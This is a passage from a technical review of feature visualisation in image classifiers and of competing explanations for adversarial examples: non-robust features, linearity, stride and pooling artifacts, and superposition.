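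Across networks, this score's correlation with the human results was 0.98. Across individual units it was 0.80, when noise in the human data would have limited even a perfect score to about 0.82. This is much better than earlier work gave reason to expect. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) compared measures of explanation quality and found that those computed without people did not reflect what helps people.

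The team also used the score to predict how well people would do on new units. From each of two networks, it picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, leaving out any that people had already seen, and tested 236 new participants on them. People did better on the high-scoring units than on the low-scoring ones, and the correlation between score and performance was 0.85.

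The score predicts human accuracy convincingly, but its success also reveals a weakness in the task. The program only compares how alike the images look and doesn't identify what the unit detects. If that is enough to match human performance, people may succeed in the same way. A high score would then mean that the photographs that activate a unit most strongly look alike, and people could still not know which part of them activates it.

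Because they no longer needed human participants, Zimmermann and colleagues could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using photographs as the references. The network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. Much of the literature on feature visualisation is about GoogLeNet, so the successes reported there may come from an unusually easy case. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. During the training of one ResNet-50, the average rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data and then declined. The team suggests that the network starts with simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones.

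### Polysemantic units and sparse autoencoders

Defenders of feature visualisation can reply that nearly all these experiments test single units, which may be polysemantic. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, no set of pictures will make it easy to predict. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel acknowledge that their approach assumes one feature per unit, and argue only that people could not have beaten chance if this were entirely wrong. Results from the automated score give the reply some support, since units in wider layers tended to score higher. This would make sense if narrow layers have to pack several features into each unit, but wider layers may also differ in other ways, such as depth.

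The reply explains the low accuracy better than it explains why people did better with photographs than with feature visualisations, because polysemantic units are a problem for photographs too.

Sparse autoencoders should help if polysemantic units are the problem, but the evidence conflicts. Zimmermann and colleagues applied their automated score to one layer's original units and to features from two kinds of sparse autoencoder, and found no systematic difference. They call this a first exploratory analysis. But the raters in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found features clearer than units.

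Raters judged whether a feature's examples made sense together, whereas the automated score estimates whether someone could pick out another extreme example. A polysemantic unit can do well on the automated score if its strongest responses are all to cats and its responses to cars are weaker. A test would probably have to include those weaker responses to show the advantage of a sparse autoencoder.

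Automated tests can score a language model's description of a feature. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), they usually measure how well the description supports predictions. OpenAI introduced this approach with GPT-4, and a later system called Delphi made it about 150 times cheaper. Other measures don't involve prediction. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes a "clarity" score for how easily people can see the common theme in a set of examples, and user studies to check such scores against human judgement.

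### Newer pictures

Fel and colleagues' study of MACO came closest to testing whether a newer method helps people predict a unit's response, and people predicted better with MACO's pictures than with those from the 2017 method. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that the team recruited 191 people online and assigned each to one of four conditions. The task covered 19 classes in three networks, and the reference images were grids of four pictures, all made by visualisation methods. The study therefore shows progress over the older method, but it didn't compare MACO with photographs. It also used class units, which are easier to name than most units in hidden layers.

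Görgün and colleagues (VITAL) and Zhou and colleagues (EnergyDPS) asked people to judge the pictures their methods made, but not to predict a unit's response from them. Both methods make more natural pictures, so they would probably narrow the gap in the first task, where resemblance helps. It is less clear that they would help with the covered photographs, where even real photographs gave no advantage.

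### Adding optimised images to photographs

In Borowski and colleagues' second experiment, going from one reference image to eighteen raised accuracy by 18 points with photographs but by only 8 with optimised images. This weakens an objection that defenders of optimised images might raise, that participants see too few images to make good predictions.

Optimised images are better than nothing and worse than photographs, but this does not settle the dispute. Researchers who use optimised images already have the photographs, so they need to know how much the optimised images add. The 2021 experiment did not quite test this, because its mixed group saw four optimised images in place of four photographs. A related method has produced one encouraging result, in which Ferrando and colleagues got better descriptions from a language model when they combined their steering method with photographs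 than when they used photographs alone.

A decisive experiment would show one group photographs and another the same photographs plus optimised images from a current method, then have both predict responses to test photographs. It would cover features from sparse autoencoders as well as single units, and draw the test photographs from the whole range of activations. Most importantly, some test photographs would separate things that usually occur together, such as birds and branches, by showing a bird in the air or a branch without a bird. If the second group predicted the responses clearly better, that would suggest people can learn something about causes from optimised images that they can't learn from photographs alone. If it did no better even on the photographs that separate these things, the main argument for preferring optimisation to a search through real images would fail.

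## The view that strange patterns are real evidence people do not use

People may be bad at predicting a unit's responses from an optimised image because what looks like static to them is real evidence that the network uses. This view is meant to explain two discoveries about image classifiers, from 2013 and 2014.

### Imperceptible changes and unrecognisable images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a particular wrong answer. For an image x and a wrong class l, they wanted the change r with the smallest norm for which the network assigns x + r to class l. An exact search is too hard, so they minimised

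c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

where the loss is high if the network gives class l a low probability, and c sets the penalty for changing the image. They adjusted c until the change was just large enough to work.

They succeeded with every image they tried, in every network they studied. They made AlexNet, an ImageNet network from 2012, classify a random selection of photographs as ostriches. The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

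Random noise has a much weaker effect. On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard to read, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

The changes also worked, to some extent, on networks they were not made for. The team split the digits into two halves and trained networks on each. Changes made to fool a network trained on the first half caused an error rate of 5.9% in a network of the same design trained on the second half, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When the team enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size gave 2.7%. These were small networks without convolution, so the rates are weak evidence about ImageNet networks. Still, a fault peculiar to one network should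 not affect another trained on different images.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated images without starting from a photograph. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to images and keeps the highest-scoring image so far for each class. In one version, the pixels started as random noise and changed independently. In the other, the program evolved a formula that turns a pixel's position into a colour, which easily produces symmetry and repetition. Visitors to a website had already used such formulas to breed pictures of recognisable objects by choosing the images they liked, so the method could produce such pictures.

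Evolution mostly produced unrecognisable images. A network for handwritten digits was soon at least 99.99% confident about images that looked nothing like digits. AlexNet was harder to fool with images whose pixels evolved independently. Its median confidence was 21.6% after 20,000 generations, although 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image that scored 99% or more. When formulas generated the images, the median reached 88.1% after 5,000 generations. Following the gradient of a class probability also produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence. Nguyen and colleagues called all of these fooling images.

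Some fooling images make a kind of sense once the viewer knows the class. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. Many images repeat one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the network relied more on parts than on the overall structure of an object. AlexNet and GoogLeNet also gave the same answer for 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet and 17.3% of those evolved for AlexNet. If their answers were unrelated, they would agree on about 0.1%.

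The team tried to fix the problem by adding a class for fooling images and retraining the network. With digits, even 15 rounds of this didn't help. With ImageNet, the median confidence of newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the breeding website into the new class, so it had apparently learned what pictures made with these formulas look like.

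Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation was that a classifier only has to draw boundaries between classes, so the region it assigns to a class can extend far beyond any training image. An image deep inside that region can get a high score without resembling anything in the class or containing any real evidence for it. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are extremely rare but lie close to almost every image. Neither explanation accounts very well for the agreement between networks.

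### What a non-robust feature is

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that different networks respond to the same strange patterns because they have learned the same facts about photographs. Training rewards any pattern that helps predict the label, so networks learn some that are too faint for people to notice and that a small change to the image can reverse.

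Their definition covers two classes, with the label y equal to 1 or −1. A feature f assigns a number to each image x, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the dataset. The feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

for some ρ above zero, where E is the average over the dataset. In other words, f tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if

E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

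for some γ above zero, where the minimum is over every permitted small change δ. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second.

Suppose a feature f is 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and no permitted change can move f by more than 0.1. Its usefulness is 1 and stays at least 0.9 under attack, so the feature is robust.

Suppose a faint pattern is spread over 10,000 pixels. In cats, each pixel is shifted by 0.005 in a fixed direction, brighter for some and darker for others. In dogs, each is shifted by the same amount in the opposite direction. Each pixel also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, so a single pixel is almost useless for telling the animals apart. But averaging all the pixels, with signs matched to the cat pattern, gives a mean of 0.005 for cats and −0.005 for dogs, with a standard deviation of only 0.25/√10,000 = 0.0025.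 The sign of this average identifies the animal about 97.7% of the time. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01 towards the other animal's pattern, the mean changes sign and accuracy falls to 2.3%.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows what real non-robust features may look like. Goh examined simple linear features for telling trucks from frogs. Those that responded to fine detail were less useful and less robust than the others, and no single feature was both useful and non-robust. But Goh could build a feature that was both by adding together many weak ones.

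*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) puts forward another hypothesis, that non-robust features are small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If this is right, people can see the evidence but would not expect something so small to matter so much.

### Training on labels that look wrong

If adversarial changes contain real evidence about a class, a network should be able to learn the class from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers.

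1. They trained an ordinary network on the original photographs.
2. For each photograph, they chose a target class and changed the photograph slightly, over 100 gradient steps, so that the network assigned it to the target. The norm of the change could be at most 0.5, which spread evenly over the image is about two brightness levels per number.
3. They relabelled the photograph with the target class. A picture of a dog might now have the label "cat", which to a person is simply a mistake.
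4. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels, and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

They chose the targets either at random or by a fixed rule that replaced each class with the next one in the list. They also repeated the experiment on a part of ImageNet with the classes merged into nine groups, such as dogs, birds and fish.

| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs |
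|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed photographs, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed photographs, labels shifted by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking because, under the fixed rule, what people see in a training picture perfectly predicts the wrong label. If every dog has the label "frog", a network that learned to recognise dogs would call every dog in the test a frog. To get a test photograph right, the network must have learned from the tiny changes instead. Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret, because dogs make up 118 of the 203 original classes in the nine groups.

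A second experiment comes closer to feature visualisation. The team started from one image and changed it until its activations in a network's last hidden layer matched those of a different photograph. They gave the new image the photograph's label. They did this with an ordinary network and with a robust one, which they had trained to resist small changes to images, and then trained a new network on each set of images in the ordinary way. The table shows the new networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 test photographs, both unaltered and under attack.

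| Training images | Unaltered | Attack of norm 0.25 | Attack of norm 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Started from other photographs, matched in the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Started from noise, matched in the ordinary network | 45.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Started from other photographs, matched in the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Started from noise, matched in the robust network | 84.1% | 48.3% | 29.4% |

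Ilyas and colleagues stress the last two rows, in which a network becomes fairly robust without special training, because its training images lack most of the non-robust features. The vulnerability must therefore depend partly on the data.

The third row is more relevant to the question of static. Its images started as noise and did not end up resembling the photographs whose activations they matched, yet a network trained only on them classified 45.6% of ordinary photographs correctly. This is good evidence that unrecognisable optimised images can contain real information about a class. But the method matches the activations of particular photographs rather than maximising the activation of one unit, so the result may not apply to every image that feature visualisation produces.

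The theory also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. The team used a ResNet-50 to make relabelled photographs and trained five other architectures on them. The architectures that learned the most from these photographs were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. We would expect this if the networks pick up the same non-robust features.

### Objections and replies

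In August 2019 Distill published six comments on the paper along with the team's replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran both began as sceptics but reproduced the experiment with the relabelled photographs. So the dispute was mostly about what the result means.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the changed photographs might contain faint traces of robust features. In the example above, f is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If the new labels are random, f is at first uncorrelated with them. But if each attack moves f by 0.1 towards the new label, the correlation becomes 0.1, and a network could learn an ordinary robust feature from it. Goh trained on the photographs with random labels, using only ten robust linear features, and reached 23.5% accuracy.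 Goh compares this with 88%, which appears to be the ImageNet result; the CIFAR-10 result was 63.3%. With the fixed rule, the same features gave 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. Goh concluded that leakage explains a substantial part of the random-label result but that the fixed-rule result stands.

The strongest challenge is Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, which describes adversarial examples that teach a new network almost nothing. The usual attack follows the gradient towards the target class, and may turn a dog into a plane partly by making the picture bluer, since planes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran wanted to avoid this, so the attack had to fool one network while ten others, trained on the same data, continued to see a dog. At each step it lowered

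L(f, x, target) + average of L(fᵢ, x, true class)

where L is the loss, f is the network to fool and the fᵢ are the ten others. In the table, a new network is one that played no part in making the attack, and the last two columns describe a network trained on the changed photographs with labels shifted by the fixed rule.

| Attack | Fools its own network | Fools a new network | Trained network gives the true class | Trained network gives the shifted class |
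|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A network trained on pictures from Nakkiran's attack learned what a person would have learned from them, and gave a dog its shifted label. A network therefore has its own blind spots as well as features it shares with other networks. Nakkiran's results also slightly weaken the claim for the usual attack. When that attack was used with a different limit on the size of the changes, the trained network gave the true class for 23.7% of test photographs and the shifted class for 40.4%, so it relied more on the visible objects than on the hidden evidence.

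Nakkiran also built a problem with no fragile evidence. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. But after a network had learned 10,000 of these images almost perfectly, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 reversed nearly all its answers.

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples are bugs and say they never meant to deny it. They argue that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because useful non-robust features would remain. They also point out that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer to other networks and that a network trained on them learns nothing useful, as their account of transfer predicts. The reply is fair, but it makes their claim more modest than the original paper's title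 suggests. Later work keeps the distinction, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that don't directly use non-robust features.

Activation maximisation follows the plain gradient, as the usual attack does, so the static it produces probably contains both shared evidence and faults specific to the network. One way to separate them, based on Nakkiran's method, is to check whether an image optimised for one network also activates others.

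Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argues that the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is just one case of learning from a network's errors. Wallace trained a network on unaltered photographs with only wrong labels, and it still did well on the test set. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this result supports their view. A mediocre network might label a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs. A new network trained on such errors learns that green suggests a frog, which is often true. This explanation seems right, but people can see green too. Wallace's experiment shows that networks can learn useful patterns from wrong labels, but the evidence that some of these patterns are invisible to people comes only from the tiny image changes in the original experiment.

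The formal definition has its own problems. Goh shows that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one produces a feature that the definition counts as useful and non-robust, even though none of its evidence is fragile. The experiment with the fixed rule excludes this explanation, because an attack would reverse only the useless part, and the useful part would teach the new network the wrong class. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because, under it, every dataset has non-robust features.

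*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are outside the original setting, in which networks learn from labels. It argues that if these features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

Other evidence doesn't involve an attack. Networks can learn from photographs that look plain grey to people because everything but the finest detail has been filtered out. One network reached 50% accuracy on the 1,000 ImageNet classes this way. The information it used was in the photographs, so that information can't be a by-product of the optimiser. But this doesn't prove that a network uses the same information when coarser detail is available.

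### Texture against shape

Some of the evidence that people neglect is visible. Geirhos and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. When the answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and the network ResNet-50 did so about 22% of the time.

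This supports the general idea that networks use predictive patterns whether or not people consider them important. It also fits the case of the spoon that activated a fur detector in GoogLeNet. But elephant skin is not a non-robust feature as Ilyas and colleagues define the term, because people can see it and a tiny change to the image doesn't remove it. The percentages also come from a 2015 network design, so they don't show how current models behave.

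In the same study, the researchers made a version of ImageNet in which texture no longer helped to identify the class. Ilyas and colleagues note that networks trained on it coped better with some kinds of damage to the image. Here too, changing the training data changed what the networks relied on.

### Legible images from robust networks

If static consists largely of non-robust features, it should disappear when a network stops using them. Adversarial training is the usual way to make this happen. At each step, the program searches for the small change to an image that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. Ilyas and colleagues used seven gradient steps for each search. A feature that the search can easily reverse does not help in this training, so the network learns to rely on others.

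Engstrom, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found that simple activation maximisation on robust networks produces recognisable objects without strong regularisation. When the team altered images of noise to match the activations of photographs, the results resembled the photographs if they used the robust network, but not if they used the ordinary one.

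For example, suppose two measurements of an image average 1 and 0.1 for cats and −1 and −0.1 for dogs. Within each class, they vary independently, with variances of 1 and 0.0025. The second measurement separates cats from dogs better, because its averages are two standard deviations from zero and those of the first are only one. The best linear classifier weights each measurement by its average for cats divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. Its gradient therefore points almost entirely along the second measurement, although cats and dogs differ ten times as much on the first. Changing an image along this gradient alters it in a way that people hardly associate with cats.

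Adversarial training works roughly like adding uncertainty to every measurement. If we add 0.25 to both variances, the weights become 0.8 and about 0.4, and the gradient now points mainly along the first measurement. Ilyas and colleagues prove a more general version of this for two classes with normally distributed measurements.

Regularisation and adversarial training make images legible for different reasons. Regularisation keeps static out of the picture without changing the network. Ilyas and colleagues object that the constraints used in visualisation therefore hide features that ordinary networks rely on. Adversarial training changes the network, so the picture can be both legible and accurate, but it shows what the robust network responds to rather than what an ordinary one would have.

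Experiments with style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of another picture, also link robustness to legibility. Style transfer works well with the older network VGG but fails with an ordinary ResNet, and Reiichiro Nakano showed in another of the Distill comments that it works with a robust ResNet. Engstrom and colleagues then measured how far a small change to an image could move each layer's activations, relative to the usual distance between images. The first few layers of VGG were almost as stable as those of the robust ResNet. This stability may also help explain why optimised pictures from VGG lacked the excess fine detail that Fel and colleagues found in pictures from a vision transformer.

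Legible images from robust networks are weaker evidence than the relabelled photographs because other theories also predict them. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute both results to interference between overlapping features. Geirhos and colleagues, in their work on feature visualisation, expected robust networks to give more reliable pictures simply because their activations change more slowly.

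### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial examples remain a problem more than a decade after their discovery. Gorton and Lewis report that these examples exist in essentially all neural networks and that researchers still don't agree on the cause. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) lists successful attacks on systems that detect and track objects, process language and recognise speech. Some alterations, known as universal perturbations, work on many inputs and several models.

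Adversarial training makes networks harder to fool, but it takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, it raised accuracy under attacks of norm 0.5 from zero to 70.9% but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95.3% to 90.8%. If non-robust features are real evidence, a network that stops using them should lose some accuracy.

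## The view that strange patterns are side effects of how networks compute

A new network trained on Nakkiran's adversarial examples learned almost nothing about the true classes, so at least some strange patterns must come from the network, not from evidence in photographs. Researchers have proposed three sources: sums over very many pixels, strides and pooling that make the gradient uneven, and features that overlap because a layer stores more of them than it has dimensions.

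Most of the experiments are on adversarial examples rather than images optimised from noise. *Feature Visualization* says the static in optimised images seems closely related to adversarial examples, and both come from following a gradient back to the pixels. But it is still an assumption that the same explanation applies to both.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like a plain weighted sum. Researchers had earlier attributed adversarial examples to extreme nonlinearity, which might make a deep network's output jump between two nearly identical images.

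Take a weighted sum of n pixels whose weights have an average size of m, and let an attacker change each pixel by at most ε. The best attack adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every term then pushes the sum upwards, and the total rises by

εmn

Even when the change to each pixel is tiny, their combined effect on a weighted sum can grow with the number of pixels. GoogLeNet's input has 150,528 numbers. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and every number changes by one brightness level (1/255) in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9. If the signs of the changes are random, most of them cancel, and the sum typically moves by only √150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 0.015. This is why random noise has little effect on a network that a much fainter attack can fool.

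Goodfellow and colleagues turned the argument into an attack that takes a single step:

x + ε sign(∇J(x))

Here J is the training loss, and the sign function keeps only the direction in which each pixel should change. On handwritten digits, with pixels from 0 to 1 and ε at 0.25, this made a simple classifier without hidden layers misclassify 99.9% of the digits. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but people can still read the digits. A change of about one brightness level was enough to alter GoogLeNet's classification of a photograph.

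Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. When each pixel can change only by a limited amount, the most damaging pattern for such a classifier is given by the sign of each of its weights. Adding or subtracting this pattern raised the error rate to 99%. The classifier responds to it more than to any other pattern within the limit, but they note that people can't readily see how it relates to 3s or 7s. An image produced by feature visualisation can therefore look meaningless even when the function it was optimised for is linear.

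The sum alone does not show that 5.9 is a large change. If the 150,528 numbers varied independently from photograph to photograph, with a standard deviation of 0.25, the activation would typically vary by about 0.97, and the attack would change it by about six times as much. But neighbouring pixels in photographs are correlated, so a filter that matches a real object can produce much larger activations. The argument is most convincing for weights that follow fine patterns, which are only faint in photographs.

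Linearity is also hard to use as an argument against the view that strange patterns are real evidence, because a faint pattern spread over 10,000 pixels can identify a cat by the same kind of sum. Linearity explains how such a pattern gains its influence, but not why the network gave it any weight.

A network with rectification consists of linear pieces, because it computes a fixed weighted sum of the pixels until some unit switches between zero and a positive value. If networks are linear around a photograph, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposes, the photograph and its attacked version should lie in the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this with a program that finds every such switch on the straight line between two images. The line from a photograph to its attacked version crossed many pieces, typically more than a line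 of the same length in a random direction. The gradient along the way differed from the gradient at the photograph by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces, so the more linear networks were harder to fool.

This refutes the strict version of the linear explanation but not a looser one, because the attacked images in this test came from the single-step method and did change the network's answer. Many small contributions can still add up if enough of them keep their sign along the way, but εmn is then a poor estimate of the total.

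### Checkerboards in the gradient

Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced one kind of noise to the way filters move across an image. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each contribute to two neurons, and pixels 2, 4 and 6 each contribute to one. If every weight is 1 and the target is the sum of the neurons, the gradient is 2 at pixels 3 and 5 and 1 at the pixels between them. In two dimensions the factors multiply, producing a checkerboard pattern in which some pixels have four times the gradient of others.

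GoogLeNet's first filters are seven pixels wide and also move two pixels at a time. Away from the borders, each pixel lies under three or four filter positions in each direction, for a total of 9, 12 or 16. A network could learn weights that even this out, but Odena and colleagues report that such weights are hard to learn. Choosing a filter width that is a multiple of the stride helps, though milder patterns often remain.

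Max pooling adds a less regular kind of noise, because the whole gradient goes to the position of the largest value in each neighbourhood. Odena and colleagues believe this explains the disorganised fine patterns they saw alongside the checkerboards.

The checkerboard is a correct result of the calculation. The activation depends more on pixel 3 than on pixel 4, so a search raises the activation faster by changing pixel 3 more. But this difference in weight depends only on where the grid of filters falls. If the photograph moves one pixel to the right, a different part of the object gets the extra weight, so the difference can't be evidence about what the photograph shows.

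The best test of this explanation involved networks that generate images. Such a generator is trained using gradients from a second network, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generated images had a strong pattern that repeated every two pixels when the second network's first layer moved its filters two pixels at a time, but the pattern was very mild when that layer used an ordinary convolution. In DeepDream, the noise was severe when the program always applied the network at the same position, and much weaker when jitter varied the position.

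However, strides and pooling can't explain all of the static. Fel and colleagues found far too much fine detail in pictures optimised for a vision transformer, but no such excess in those optimised for VGG. VGG pools repeatedly, while the transformer has no pooling and cuts the image into squares that do not overlap. If strides and pooling were the main cause, VGG's pictures should have been noisier. Cutting the image into squares might leave a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels, but that would not account for noise between neighbouring pixels.

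Odena and colleagues also suggest that uneven gradients could make networks easier to fool, because a small change to the most influential pixels would have an outsized effect. They did not investigate this.

### Features that share dimensions

A layer with n units has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. It can hold many more if the directions are allowed to overlap a little, and this is superposition. Write the layer's activations as

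h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₖfₖ

where each f is the direction of one feature, with a length of 1, and each a is the strength of that feature in the current image. To read off feature j, a later layer multiplies h by fⱼ:

fⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(fⱼ · fᵢ), summed over every i other than j

The term aⱼ is the correct value, and the sum is interference. The overlap fⱼ · fᵢ is 0 for two directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. When there are more features than dimensions, the overlaps can't all be zero.

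This does little harm on ordinary photographs. Most features are absent from any one image, so most of the a's are zero, and a negative bias followed by rectification removes small totals. But suppose 20 features each overlap the target by 0.1, and an attacker raises each by 0.2. Each feature then adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to the target. A threshold of 0.1 would suppress one such contribution, but all 20 add up to 0.4, so the target feature activates even though it is not in the image.

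With only 20 features, this attack is inefficient. If the features respond to separate parts of the input, the change has a norm of 0.2 × √20 ≈ 0.89, whereas raising the target's own input by 0.4 would have had the same effect with a norm of 0.4. But if 2,000 features each overlap the target by 0.1, raising each by 0.002 also adds 0.4, with a norm of only 0.002 × √2,000 ≈ 0.09. The more features a layer packs in, the smaller the change an indirect attack can use.

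This would explain why the patterns look like static. The image contains traces of many features that are unrelated to the target except that their directions overlap with it, and each trace is too faint to recognise. Gorton and Lewis propose this explanation for the noise in adversarial examples, and a search that starts from noise and maximises one unit could collect the same traces. They add that the interference can grow from layer to layer, because falsely activated features in one layer interfere with others in the next.

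The danger is that an attacker can choose which features to raise. *The Ball and the Box* (2026), a mathematical study of computation in superposition, gives reliability guarantees that average over sets of active features chosen without regard to their overlaps. It notes that these guarantees offer no protection against an adversary who picks the worst set.

### Intervening on superposition and on robustness

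Gorton and Lewis tested the idea with a toy model that has to squeeze 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU is rectification. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′. If all the features are always active, the model does best by representing only a few of them cleanly. It represents many more when features are rarely active, because they then rarely collide. The researchers could therefore control superposition by changing how often features were active. Each represented feature has a direction of length about 1, so dividing the sum of the squared weights by 20 gives the number of features per dimension.

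They trained 30 models this way and attacked each with changes of up to 10% of the average input norm. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that vulnerability to attacks of this size increases more than threefold as superposition forms.

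The second intervention tested the reverse direction. Gorton and Lewis trained new toy models on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs, and these models stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary models trained on equally sparse data. In the pair they examined in detail, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary model as in the robust one. The robust models were often harder to fool than their number of features per dimension would suggest, so the arrangement of the features must matter as well as their number.

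Nobody knows the true features of a real network, and Gorton and Lewis could not set the amount of superposition directly. Instead, they varied the robustness and estimated the effect on superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ImageNet ResNet18 networks that had undergone adversarial training at four strengths, including none. With the number of active features fixed at 8, 16 or 32, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because features should be harder for an autoencoder to separate when they are more numerous and overlap more.

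They could not think of another reason for the lower error, but adversarial training could also lower it by making the activations less varied. If the network drops its fine-grained features, the remaining activations may vary less, and a few active features would then reconstruct them better even if the amount of overlap had not changed.

They also counted the active autoencoder features for ordinary and attacked photographs. In the last stage of the network, an ordinary photograph activated about 126 features, while one attacked in many small steps activated about 351. The theory predicts such an increase, but the single-step attack raised the count only to about 128. The autoencoder was also trained on ordinary activations, so it might need extra features to describe any unusual ones, whether or not the attack worked by interference.

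Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a different measure and got a more complicated result. They recorded each autoencoder feature's share p of the total activation and calculated

F = exp(−Σ p log p)

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one of the four has a share of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, F is about 2.6, because the rarer features count for less. Dividing F by the number of units gives the amount of superposition. In toy models where the true value was known, the correlation between this measure and the true value was 0.94.

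Adversarial training did not reduce superposition everywhere, which it should do if superposition causes vulnerability. The effective number of features rose by up to 100% in networks separating two classes, but fell by up to 60% in those separating ten. Narrow networks tended to lose features and wide ones to gain them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features while the later ones gained many.

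Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity can become more robust by adding features, whereas one without it must drop some. This may be compatible with what Gorton and Lewis found, since ResNet18 is small and would have little spare capacity for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The result rules out the simple claim that a network becomes robust by reducing superposition. Robustness could still come from making the overlap between features less harmful, because F measures only how many features a layer uses.

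### Attacks that follow the overlaps

If attacks work through interference, the overlaps between features should predict what each attack looks like. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on the one part of a classifier where the feature directions are known. A class's logit is the dot product of the last layer's activations and that class's weights, so the weights give the class's direction. When there are more classes than dimensions, these directions must overlap.

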